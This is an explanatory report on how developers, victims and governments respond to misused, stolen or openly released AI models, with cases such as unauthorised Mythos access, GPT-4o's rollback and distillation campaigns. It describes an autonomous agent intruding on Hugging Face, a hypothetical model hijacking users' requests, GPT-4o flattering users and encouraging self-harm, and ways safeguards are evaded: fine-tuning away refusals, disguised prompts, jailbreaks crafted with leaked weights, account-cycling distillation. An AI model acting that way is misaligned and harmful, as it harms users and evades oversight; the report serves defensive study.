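# Responding to a stolen or misused AI model: who has the information and the means, and what open weights change

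## What it means for a model to be misused, stolen or openly released

Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, distribute them in two main ways. Some keep the model on computers they control and sell access to it, while others publish it so that anyone can download a copy. People can use either kind to do something dangerous, such as breaking into a company's network or making a poison. Once someone discovers the misuse, the developer, the firm whose machines run the model, the victim, outside researchers or a government might be able to respond. Which of them can help depends largely on where the model is running and who has a copy.

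In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company did not know at the time which model powered the agents. The attacker could have bypassed the refusals of a model that another company runs as a service, or used a downloaded model with no restrictions. Only in the first case could a company close the attacker's account.

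### Weights, access and safeguards

A model's weights are the learned numbers it uses to turn a request into an answer. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Producing the weights is the expensive part. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directs a research centre at the think tank RAND, cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, two leading models of the time. Nevo put the cost of having a finished model process a thousand tokens (several hundred words) at less than half a cent. A thief would still need some computing power and skill, and perhaps details of the model's architecture, but Nevo called these "fairly small potatoes".

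With hosted access, the user types into an app, or the user's software sends requests through an API (a channel by which one program calls another), and machines controlled by the developer or a partner send back the output. The user never receives the weights. A model available only this way is a closed model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of them come without their training code and data, and some carry restrictive licences. For someone responding to an attack, those differences usually matter less than whether the weights have left the developer's control.

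Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes so that it writes better ones. The same technique can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API. The customer can then use the adapted model but doesn't get a copy of its weights.

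A model's safeguards can be external or built into its weights. External safeguards include filters that scan requests for questions about nerve agents and identity checks on new accounts. Someone who runs the weights on a private machine can leave these out. Built-in safeguards are copied with the weights. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for ransomware, or removes texts about dangerous viruses from its training data, every copy starts out with that refusal or gap in knowledge. An attacker has to do some work to get past a built-in safeguard, though Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any of them.

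### Four situations

The word "misuse" covers cases in which the wrongdoer holds quite different things.

| Situation | Where the model runs | What the wrongdoer holds | Who else can study the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer misuse | Machines of the developer or a partner | An ordinary account | The developer and those it chooses |
| Stolen access | Machines of the developer or a partner | A way in that the developer never granted | The developer and those it chooses |
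| Stolen weights | Machines the wrongdoer picks | A copy of the model | The developer and those it chooses |
| Published weights | Machines the wrongdoer picks | A copy of the model | Anyone |

Customer misuse is the most familiar of these. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal investigation into people who had asked ChatGPT the summer before how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, told the newspaper that most of the relevant queries concerned poisons. Scientists and defence experts apparently later reviewed material from these cases to judge how accurate and helpful ChatGPT had been. A company can review conversations like this because they pass through its service.

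When someone steals access to a model, the model stays with its host, but an unauthorised person can use it. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that a group had been using Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with leaked knowledge of Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was located. It had reportedly used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. A host can cut off such a group, but it first has to find out how the group got in, which in this case was through another firm.

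The theft of a closed model's weights changes the situation much more, because the copy runs without the developer's filters, account checks or monitoring, and the thief can fine-tune away the trained refusals. Nevo said that at that point "there's almost nothing to stop an actor" from abusing the model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so most claims about the aftermath of a theft rely on analogy with models whose developers published the weights.

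The analogy with open release holds for the attacker, who can do the same things with stolen weights as with downloaded ones. Bengio and colleagues add that a stolen model may come "potentially without any of the mitigations" of a planned release. A developer who plans to publish a model can filter the training data, bring in auditors beforehand or release the model in stages to larger and larger groups. A developer who never meant to publish may have relied instead on external safeguards, which don't come with the weights. Closed models are also more capable on average than open ones.

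Theft differs from open release for defenders because fewer of them can study the model. After an open release, any researcher can download the weights, fine-tune them to see the worst they can do, and test defences against the result. After a theft, the developer can still study its own copy, but outside researchers and the public have to rely on what the developer tells them or lets them test. This disadvantage is partly offset by the fact that a thief may keep the weights private, in which case far fewer people can misuse them.

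When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives out copies on purpose. This matters because open-weight models are capable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the closed frontier. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the performance of leading American models in July 2026 at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

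Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. It doesn't fit neatly into any of the four cases. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six China-based AI firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). No weights leave the developer's machines. While the distiller is querying the model, the activity looks like customer misuse or stolen access, and the host can try to detect and block it. Afterwards the distiller has a separate model, which may be weaker than the original, and the host has no more control over it than over a stolen copy.

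### The stages of a response

Incident response is the organised handling of a security failure. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) define an incident broadly in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their definition covers any event that unlawfully endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a computer system, and any violation of law or of an acceptable-use policy. Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality. A customer who asks a hosted model for malware hasn't broken into any system but has probably violated the provider's policy. If a criminal downloads a published model and uses it to attack a hospital, the incident begins at the hospital and doesn't touch the developer's own systems.

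The usual stages of incident response are preparation, detection, containment, recovery and learning. A developer prepares by keeping logs and deciding in advance who may restrict a model. Detection means noticing that something is wrong and working out what. Containment stops the damage from spreading, for instance by disconnecting an infected machine or suspending an account. Recovery returns systems to normal, and learning uses the findings to improve protection. An earlier edition of the guide showed these stages as a circle, with the lessons at the end, and was written on the assumption that most incidents would be over in a day or two. Nelson and colleagues write that recovery now often takes weeks or months, and that responders should often share lessons as soon as they have them.

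Security organisations have started to adapt the scheme to AI. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, released a response framework in November 2025 because traditional ones "aren't designed to handle" threats such as model theft (OASIS Open, *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing*, 2025). In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues ranked possible security projects, drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Incident response frameworks and playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness.

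Containment can refer to the victim's network or to the model. The victim can contain the attack on its own network by fixing the vulnerability and changing the passwords. Containing the model means stopping the attacker from using it again against anyone, which is possible only if somebody other than the attacker controls the machine it runs on.

### Who knows, who can act, and whom the action binds

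Arguments about who should respond tend to run together three questions that have separate answers.

The first is who knows enough to act, which depends on the action. Hugging Face did not know which model it was facing, but it could throw the intruder out because it knew which of its systems the intruder had entered and how. It lacked the information needed to identify the attacker's account with a model provider.

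After a theft of weights, the developer may understand the stolen model better than anyone else but have no way to switch off the copy. In the Mythos case, by contrast, Anthropic presumably could have cut the group off from the day it got in, but it did not know the group was there.

Finally, an action might not restrict the person doing harm. A new filter on a hosted service, however good, restricts everyone who uses the service but not someone running a copy of the same model at home. Many measures that people propose after an incident are well informed and feasible but restrict only users who weren't causing harm.

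### Two claims about the response

The first claim to test is that only the developer has the information needed to respond. The case for it is strongest for a hosted model, whose developer can have records of the attacker's prompts and the model's answers, the account details, the training data and the results of internal tests. The victim sees only what reached its own network, so nobody can establish without the developer whether a safeguard failed or how many other customers are trying the same thing.

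Researchers who write about AI incidents describe advantages that developers have in information and computing power, but none seems to claim that only developers have the information and means to respond to a stolen or misused model. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) identifies seven advantages that AI companies have over people seeking evidence from them, including access to the model, its data, its documentation, its usage logs and the computing power for tests. Deployers (firms that put a model into use, often one that another company built) have these advantages as well as developers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep such material and give it to investigators on request, which assumes that the information can be shared. Even *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a response framework built around the developer,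 calls for involving outside auditors, rival developers and government agencies. Bengio and colleagues note that governments also have classified intelligence about attackers that developers cannot see.

People disagree about the second claim, which concerns open distribution. One side holds that publishing the weights makes mitigation after release harder. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the developer of a closed model can still update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down after release. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. When outsiders found in 2025 that an update had made the hosted GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

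The other side holds that openness makes mitigation easier. The fullest recent statement of this view is Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August. The signatories argue that many teams examining a model will find and fix more flaws than one company can and, similarly, that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They also argue that defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need models of comparable ability.

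Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later in a post on the company's website. He opposed a ban on open-weight models and agreed with much of the letter, but thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence against it would take years to roll out. He wanted testing before release to settle such questions. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the signatories build on open ones or rent out the computers that run them.

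These sources agree that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are published. The letter concedes that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) favours open release overall, but also counts the inability to roll a model back as a net negative. The sources disagree about whether the extra people who can then study the model, and use it to defend themselves, reduce harm by more than the loss of control increases it. The answer could well differ between software flaws, which a defender can sometimes fix within days, and pathogens.

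## What a developer can do while it still hosts the model

A developer that hosts its model can refuse some requests, slow them down or stop answering altogether. *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorts these options. They use the term "deployment corrections" for restrictions that a developer places on a model already in use. These can limit who uses the model, how often they use it, what the model can do or what people may use it for. In the extreme case, the developer shuts the model down. The three had models like GPT-4 and Claude in mind and left out open-weight models, for which they considered these restrictions "largely unenforceable".

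### Five kinds of restriction

Blocking a single user disturbs the fewest people. The developer blocks a user after linking their account to misuse, or because it expects misuse from a group they belong to. It enforces the block by internet address or identity check. This works only if the developer can tell its users apart. It can identify people who pay it directly fairly easily, but when people use the model through another company's app, it may see only the app's account. A blocked user can also open a new account.

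A developer can also serve only approved users (an allowlist). This makes sense when the attackers are numerous or unknown. But everyone else loses access, including people who did nothing wrong, and an attacker who gets hold of an approved account can still use the model.

A developer can limit how often its model is used, for example by capping the number of prompts a user can send in an hour or the number of applications that can run on the model. These limits help when the harm depends on volume. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit at customers' request, which lets agents run on the model without constant interruptions. Journalists then discover that a political opposition has been using such agents to destabilise a small country's government, and the company's security team learns about it from the news. The company restores the old limit for everyone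 except approved customers such as emergency services, spends several months identifying the culprits, and then lifts the limit again.

The company can impose a rate limit just by counting requests, so it can act before it knows who is responsible. Legitimate heavy users will find the service slower or temporarily unusable. The limit does little against someone who needs a single answer, such as a recipe for a poison, and an attacker who needs many answers can spread the requests over many accounts.

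A developer might instead leave everyone's access alone and restrict what the model does. It can filter out answers that look like malware or the genome of a virus, reduce the amount of text the model takes into account at once, stop customers from fine-tuning, or prevent the model from setting itself new sub-goals. These measures target types of content or behaviour, so the developer has to see the model's inputs and outputs and recognise dangerous ones. Some honest users will be refused wrongly, and applications that rely on very long prompts may stop working. People get past filters by disguising their requests. The developer can also retrain the model, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that one common method, which trains the model on people's ratings of its answers, steers it away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying ability.

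Their second scenario shows that hosting a model doesn't fully protect its developer when another company's weights leak. Someone leaks the weights of a capable model, and people use it to write prompts that trick a stronger, hosted model into giving dangerous answers. The hosted model's developer can't repair its filters as fast as new tricks appear. It considers keeping the service open only to approved customers, but decides that the leaked model might help attackers hack into those accounts, so it withdraws its own model from everyone until it has trained better defences.

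A developer can restrict the purposes its model is used for. It might forbid customers to put the model in charge of anything where a failure could cause serious harm, such as a self-driving car, and ban those who do it anyway. It could also offer a narrower version, fine-tuned for one application, or cut the model off from the web and other tools. To enforce a rule about purposes, the developer has to know what its customers are doing, and the text of a request often doesn't reveal this. A program's owner and an attacker might use the same words to ask for help finding its weak points. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want identity checks on customers, though a customer with a real name and company can still lie about the purpose. Cutting off a tool works even when customers lie, but it also takes the tool away from honest customers.

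Shutdown can mean taking a model off the market, cutting the power to the machines that run it, or deleting it. The developer may also promise not to bring the model back until independent reviewers approve. Shutdown requires less information than any other correction, because the developer only has to know that continuing is too dangerous, not who is misusing the model or how. A developer that knows little about an attack therefore tends to restrict a lot of people. Shutdown fails if somebody else has a copy, unless a cloud provider finds the copy on its machines and stops it. It also fails if the developer is too reluctant to act in time.

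### Deciding before the emergency

A large developer can presumably apply most of these restrictions within hours, but deciding to apply them may take longer. O'Brien and colleagues recommend doing much of the work before an incident. Their process has four stages, adapted from the US standards institute's guide to incident response: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up.

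To prepare, the developer lists the ways someone might use the model to cause a catastrophe and decides what evidence of each will trigger a response. For biological weapons, this might be proof that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Managers would then meet immediately and move everyone except safety-critical customers back to the previous model. The developer also writes its right to do this into its contracts and agrees on fallbacks, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff, with customers who can't go without the service.

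Someone must also have the authority to act. In the third scenario, a model begins to hijack other users' requests between one and two in the morning. An automatic rule cuts off most customers once users have marked more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. The security team on duty works out that the model's behaviour isn't an ordinary fault. The written plan allows the team to shut the model down while the chief executive is asleep, and it does. O'Brien and colleagues compare such arrangements to the cord on Toyota's production line, which any worker could pull to stop the line.

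Monitoring covers the model's inputs and outputs, repeated tests of its abilities, user complaints, and press reports. Staff have to distinguish real incidents from authorised security tests and false alarms. If false alarms are too common, staff stop taking alarms seriously, and if alarms trigger a shutdown automatically, each false one cuts off every customer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild measures such as filtering and a high one for shutdown.

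In the execution stage, the developer contains the harm and then repairs the cause. If a user has already shared a pathogen's design, closing their account won't contain that incident, though it may prevent another. Sometimes it's better to wait before acting, because an attacker who thinks nobody has noticed may reveal who they are and how to keep them out. Afterwards, the developer decides whether the model can return to service, ideally once outside auditors have tested the repair. It also compensates customers where necessary and works out why its earlier checks missed the problem.

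### A quick reversal: GPT-4o

OpenAI's reversal of the flattering GPT-4o update largely matched the framework, though there was no attacker. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the new version fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend and by Sunday were sure that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The whole episode lasted about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced the reversal while the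 company was still testing a lasting fix.

This was easy because OpenAI still had the earlier version and controlled the machines that ran ChatGPT. It also didn't have to identify anyone, since the fault affected the model everyone was using, and nobody was trying to hide the problem or keep the faulty version for themselves.

Even so, OpenAI noticed the flattery late. Before the launch, some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for flattery. The other tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made it more agreeable. If so, users' approval helped cause the fault and also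 made the trial results look better than they should have. OpenAI has since said that it will hold back a launch over behaviour problems, even when test results and user ratings look good.

### Two weeks or more inside Claude Mythos Preview

Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview began on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model and said only selected organisations would get it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group behind it communicated in a private channel on the chat service Discord. According to Fortune, the group guessed the model's address with the help of information leaked from Mercor, an AI training start-up that hackers had broken into.

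The access became public because the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, as eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* recounts. Anthropic said it was looking into a report of unauthorised access, which suggests that it too learned of the access from outside, though its own monitoring may also have picked something up. The group could still use the model when Fortune covered the story on 23 April, so the access lasted at least two weeks. According to later reporting by the trade site VKTR, Anthropic had still not confirmed whether it had cut the group off, or whether it knew exactly how the group had got in. There seems to be no public account of how the access ended.

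Anthropic had in effect put Mythos Preview behind an allowlist, and the group got in through a contractor with permitted access. If the requests came from a vendor's systems, they may have looked like the vendor's own work. If the group avoided cyberattacks, as it said it did, a filter for harmful requests would probably not have caught it, and Anthropic would have needed to notice that the people making the requests were unauthorized. This is partly guesswork, since most of what is known about the group's conduct comes from the group itself. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, which is reassuring about the weights but doesn't show what the group did with the model.

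### Switching a model off for everyone

Two months later Anthropic had to withdraw two newer models within hours of a government order. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched only days earlier. Anthropic disabled both models late that day, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The order applied even to citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic closed the models to Americans too, because it's hard to restrict use by nationality alone.

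The government had formally asked Anthropic to restrict only some users, based on their citizenship. An internet address gives a rough idea of where someone is, and a payment card may show which bank they use, but neither reveals citizenship. Anthropic therefore couldn't apply the narrow restriction, at least not overnight, and restricted everyone instead. It's hard to say whether the order was a response to actual misuse. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government cited national security but had not published the order's text.

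Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic said the same day that it would begin restoring access on 1 July, in a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. The models came back gradually, with a new classifier, a program that sorts what passes through the service, to block exploit attempts, as Kanchwala reported in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. A restriction on capabilities thus replaced the shutdown, which had left customers without the models for nearly three weeks.

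The withdrawal might have done far more damage if the models had been on the market for a year. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point about two earlier withdrawals. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days, before other products depended on either. Once a model runs inside the software of energy companies or emergency services, a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths. A substitute helps only if the customer's application works with it. For example, an application that sends long prompts will break if the substitute is an older model that accepts only shorter ones.

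Developers also have reasons to hesitate. They lose income while a model is off and may lose customers permanently. Some contracts promise that the service will be available for a minimum share of the time, so a developer that shuts a model down as a precaution may have to pay for breaking that promise. It may also suspect that a rival will keep selling an equally dangerous model, or that an open-weight model will soon catch up, in which case the shutdown would cost it a great deal and protect the public only briefly. O'Brien and colleagues suggest exceptions in contracts, industry-wide rules, and a shared insurance fund like those shipowners use. They call for more work on all of these.

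The reversals of 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence of how a company would behave under such pressure. OpenAI could give its users a working earlier version within a day, and the fault was embarrassing the company. Anthropic acted under a government order. A harder test would be a profitable model that some customers were using to hurt strangers, with no order to withdraw it and no good replacement.

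### Distillation and the return of banned users

Developers have a stronger incentive to act against distillation, because the people abusing the service are building a rival product. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of harvesting Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, though DeepSeek's included requests for Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which produces valuable training material.

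Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers. A single prompt in such a campaign can look innocent. One of Anthropic's examples asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same ability. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. Anthropic used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's campaign to particular researchers there, and the metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other firms had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms.

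A limit on each account wouldn't have helped much either, because sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Banning accounts didn't solve the problem. When Anthropic closed one, the reseller opened another, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 at the same time, mixing the harvesting with the requests of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic says that it detected this campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. It doesn't say whether it had detected the campaign by the time the traffic moved, or how quickly it stopped the campaign.

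In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said the US government would share intelligence about the campaigns with American AI companies and help them develop defences (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Uren doubted that the plan would frighten the Chinese companies (*U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

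On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named and wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. According to the agencies, the campaigns go back to at least late 2024, more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The companies had bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If a provider blocked one route to a model, their software automatically switched to another.

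Moonshot is the clearest example of a user that came back after being caught. The agencies say it trained its model Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, more than three months after Anthropic publicly named Moonshot and described how it caught the company. Fable 5 was switched off for much of June, and Kimi K3 came out in July, so Moonshot seems to have gathered the data within weeks.

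Some of the advisory's details need caution. The agencies date DeepSeek's harvesting for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of sources includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, long after R1 came out early that year. The agencies may also have relied partly on data from the companies that complained, which would make the advisory less independent of Anthropic's report than it appears. Still, the advisory and Anthropic's report agree on the main methods, and Anthropic's description of how it traced the accounts is specific enough to be fairly convincing.

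As immediate measures, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers look for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that goes straight to its maximum usage, and share findings with other model developers, cloud companies and resellers. Sharing matters because a campaign spread over several services can look small on each one, so no single developer has all the information it needs, even about the misuse of its own model. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators this way and has tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which the harvesters had exploited most.

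The agencies' remaining suggestion is to make the answers given to suspected harvesters less useful for training, through changes subtle enough that the harvesters don't notice. Anthropic is working on something similar. Harvesters would take longer to realise they need a new account than they would after a ban. But a developer that suspects the wrong customer would be giving a paying user slightly worse answers without saying so. Anthropic says it wants to avoid harming legitimate customers, which will be difficult when a reseller mixes legitimate and harvesting traffic in the same accounts. The agencies also say that harvesters check the quality of the answers they receive to detect such countermeasures.

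All these measures affect only future requests, not answers that a harvester has already stored. Anthropic expects models trained on such answers to lack most of the original's safeguards. Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models three months after Kratsios argued in April that companies building on harvested answers should have little confidence in the results. It is unclear how much of its ability came from Claude, since Moonshot also did its own training. Even if Anthropic closes every account that Moonshot has used, Kimi K3 will work as well as before. Moonshot can't recall the model either, because it has published the weights.

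## What responders need to know, and who knows it

In most incidents, no single organisation knows everything responders need to know. Anthropic could trace the harvesting of Claude to particular researchers because every request had passed through its service. If someone attacks a hospital with a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, Moonshot will have no record of the requests, and the investigation will have to start with whatever the intruder left on the hospital's computers. Moonshot will still know more than anyone else about how it trained the model.

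### What a response has to find out

When the model is hosted, responders usually start with usage logs and account details. These show which account sent the harmful requests, what the model answered and whether other accounts were doing the same. The company needs them to decide whom to block, which possible victims to warn and what to give the police. But the logs may be incomplete. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* points out that ordinary security monitoring doesn't capture unusual patterns in a model's answers, and that privacy settings leave investigators with even less. A company that deletes prompts after a few days to protect its customers' privacy may be unable to reconstruct an attack that began a month ago. Microsoft advises companies to decide how to balance privacy and investigation before an incident.

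The urgency of the response depends largely on what the model can do without its safeguards. If a stolen model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the makers of that software should start looking for them immediately. If it can only write phishing emails slightly better than models anyone can download, the theft is mainly a commercial loss. To find out what a thief could get from the model, someone has to test a version that doesn't refuse requests, because refusals in the version on sale hide some of the model's abilities.

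Information about a model's training data and known flaws helps in repairing it. Suppose a model has explained how to make a virus more infectious. If it learned this from a few specialised papers, the developer could leave them out when training the next model, but that wouldn't help much if the model worked the method out from general biology. Old test results may show that the developer already knew about the weakness, and perhaps how to fix it. Microsoft warns that the training data, later fine-tuning, documents the model looked up and the user's prompt can produce a failure together, so there is sometimes no single cause to find.

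Responders also have to know how the safeguards work, or they may repair the wrong one. A filter that missed a disguised request needs retraining, but retraining it won't stop an intruder who logs in with a contractor's password. After a theft, responders can use the same knowledge to work out how much protection the stolen copy still has.

After a theft, responders need to know what the thief took and when. The thief may have copied all the weights or only some, from the current model or an old one, with or without the software needed to run it. An incomplete copy may be of little use, in which case the developer can concentrate on fixing the weakness that allowed the theft. The date narrows down which employees, passwords and machines to examine, and shows how long the thief has had to fine-tune the model.

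The victim's own systems contain traces of which machines the intruder entered, which commands ran and what data left. The victim can use these traces to remove the intruder and decide what to restore from backups. It is harder to work out from them which model the intruder used.

Finally, responders need to know where copies of the model are running, because this determines whether anyone can switch them off. A cloud provider can stop a copy on its own machines if it learns which customer is running it.

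A company can act before it has all this information. Microsoft recommends being able to carry out at least one containment measure within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to learn the cause. The missing information matters more for later decisions, such as whether to lift a restriction and whom else to warn.

### Who holds the information

Hosting companies and cloud providers are easy to confuse as possible holders of this information. A hosting company runs a model and answers users' requests. It may be the developer, a partner of the developer or, for an open-weight model, any firm that has downloaded the weights. A cloud provider rents out the computers. It normally knows who is paying and how much computing power they use, but may not know which model is running or what users ask it.

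| Information | Misused hosted model | Stolen closed weights | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs and account identities | The hosting company, often the developer; the cloud provider has billing records | The thief; a cloud provider if the thief rents machines, but only billing records | Companies that host the model for others; on a private machine, only the user |
| Abilities without safeguards | The developer and the testers it admits, who may include a government's | The same, plus the thief | Anyone with the skill and computing power to test the model |
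| Training data and known flaws | The developer | The developer | The developer, though outsiders can find flaws themselves |
| How the safeguards work | The developer and the hosting company | The developer; the thief can study the built-in ones | Anyone, for built-in safeguards; each host, for its own filters |
| What the intruder took, and when | The developer, or the vendor whose access the intruder used | The developer and any cloud provider that stored the weights; perhaps a government | Doesn't apply; the download site has a count of downloads |
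| Traces on the victim's systems | The victim and the investigators it hires | The victim and the investigators it hires | The victim and the investigators it hires |
| Where copies are running | The developer and the hosting company | The thief; perhaps a cloud provider or a government | Nobody has a full list; each provider can check its own machines |

A developer that hosts its own model has almost everything in the first column, but not the traces on the victim's systems. It may not recognise an attack from its logs alone, because an intruder's requests can look innocent. If the victim supplies the times and internet addresses of the attack, the developer can search its logs for matching requests. When a partner hosts the model, the partner may have the logs, and the developer then has to ask for them.

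After a theft, the developer knows as much about the model as before but can't see any requests to the stolen copy. Cloud providers then become more important. If the developer stored the weights on rented machines, the provider may have separate records of large transfers, which an intruder inside the developer's network might be unable to erase. If the thief rents machines to run the copy, the provider of those machines has the thief's payment details but may not know that the customer is connected to a theft. A government might learn from its intelligence services who has the weights but might not want to reveal how it knows.

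In all three situations, only the developer has the training data, the internal test results and knowledge of the flaws found before release, at least at first. In each case, it gets the traces on the victim's systems only if the victim hands them over. It also can't see what people do with answers they've saved, or how they use copies of the model on machines it can't access.

### What published weights reveal

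Publication makes two of the items discoverable by outsiders: what the model can do without its safeguards, and how its built-in safeguards work.

Discoverable information may still go undiscovered, because large models need expensive machines and good tests of, say, biological knowledge need specialists. On the day of release, the developer probably still knows more than outsiders, since it has had the model for months. Outsiders may catch up or overtake it within weeks if many of them look, but they may never look at a little-known model. Some information that only the developer had becomes available to anyone willing to do the work, including attackers.

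The weights don't show what data the model was trained on. Researchers can sometimes get a model to recite passages it memorised, but these don't show what else was in the data, and failing to extract a passage doesn't prove it wasn't there. The weights also don't show which dangerous abilities the developer looked for in its internal tests, which it found, or which attacks on the safeguards succeeded before release. A developer may publish a summary of these tests, but outsiders can't check it for omissions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, complain that public information about leading models rarely includes exact test conditions or shows whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

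Publishing a model also doesn't reveal who is running it or for what. Download counts don't show how many users it has, because one person may download it repeatedly and one download may serve thousands. Open release therefore tends to improve responders' knowledge of the model and reduce their knowledge of the people misusing it. Knowledge of the model helps defenders in general to prepare, but an investigator trying to stop a particular attacker mostly needs information about who is misusing it.

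### How the developer's information gets out

Much of this information becomes public only because the developer chooses to publish it. OpenAI has issued reports on malicious use of its models since February 2024, and Anthropic published similar reports in 2025. They describe the methods of scammers and state-backed groups and give examples of accounts that the companies closed. Each company decides which cases to include and how much to say about its own failures. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that reviews AI companies' safety practices, lists these reports, but in late 2025 it found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

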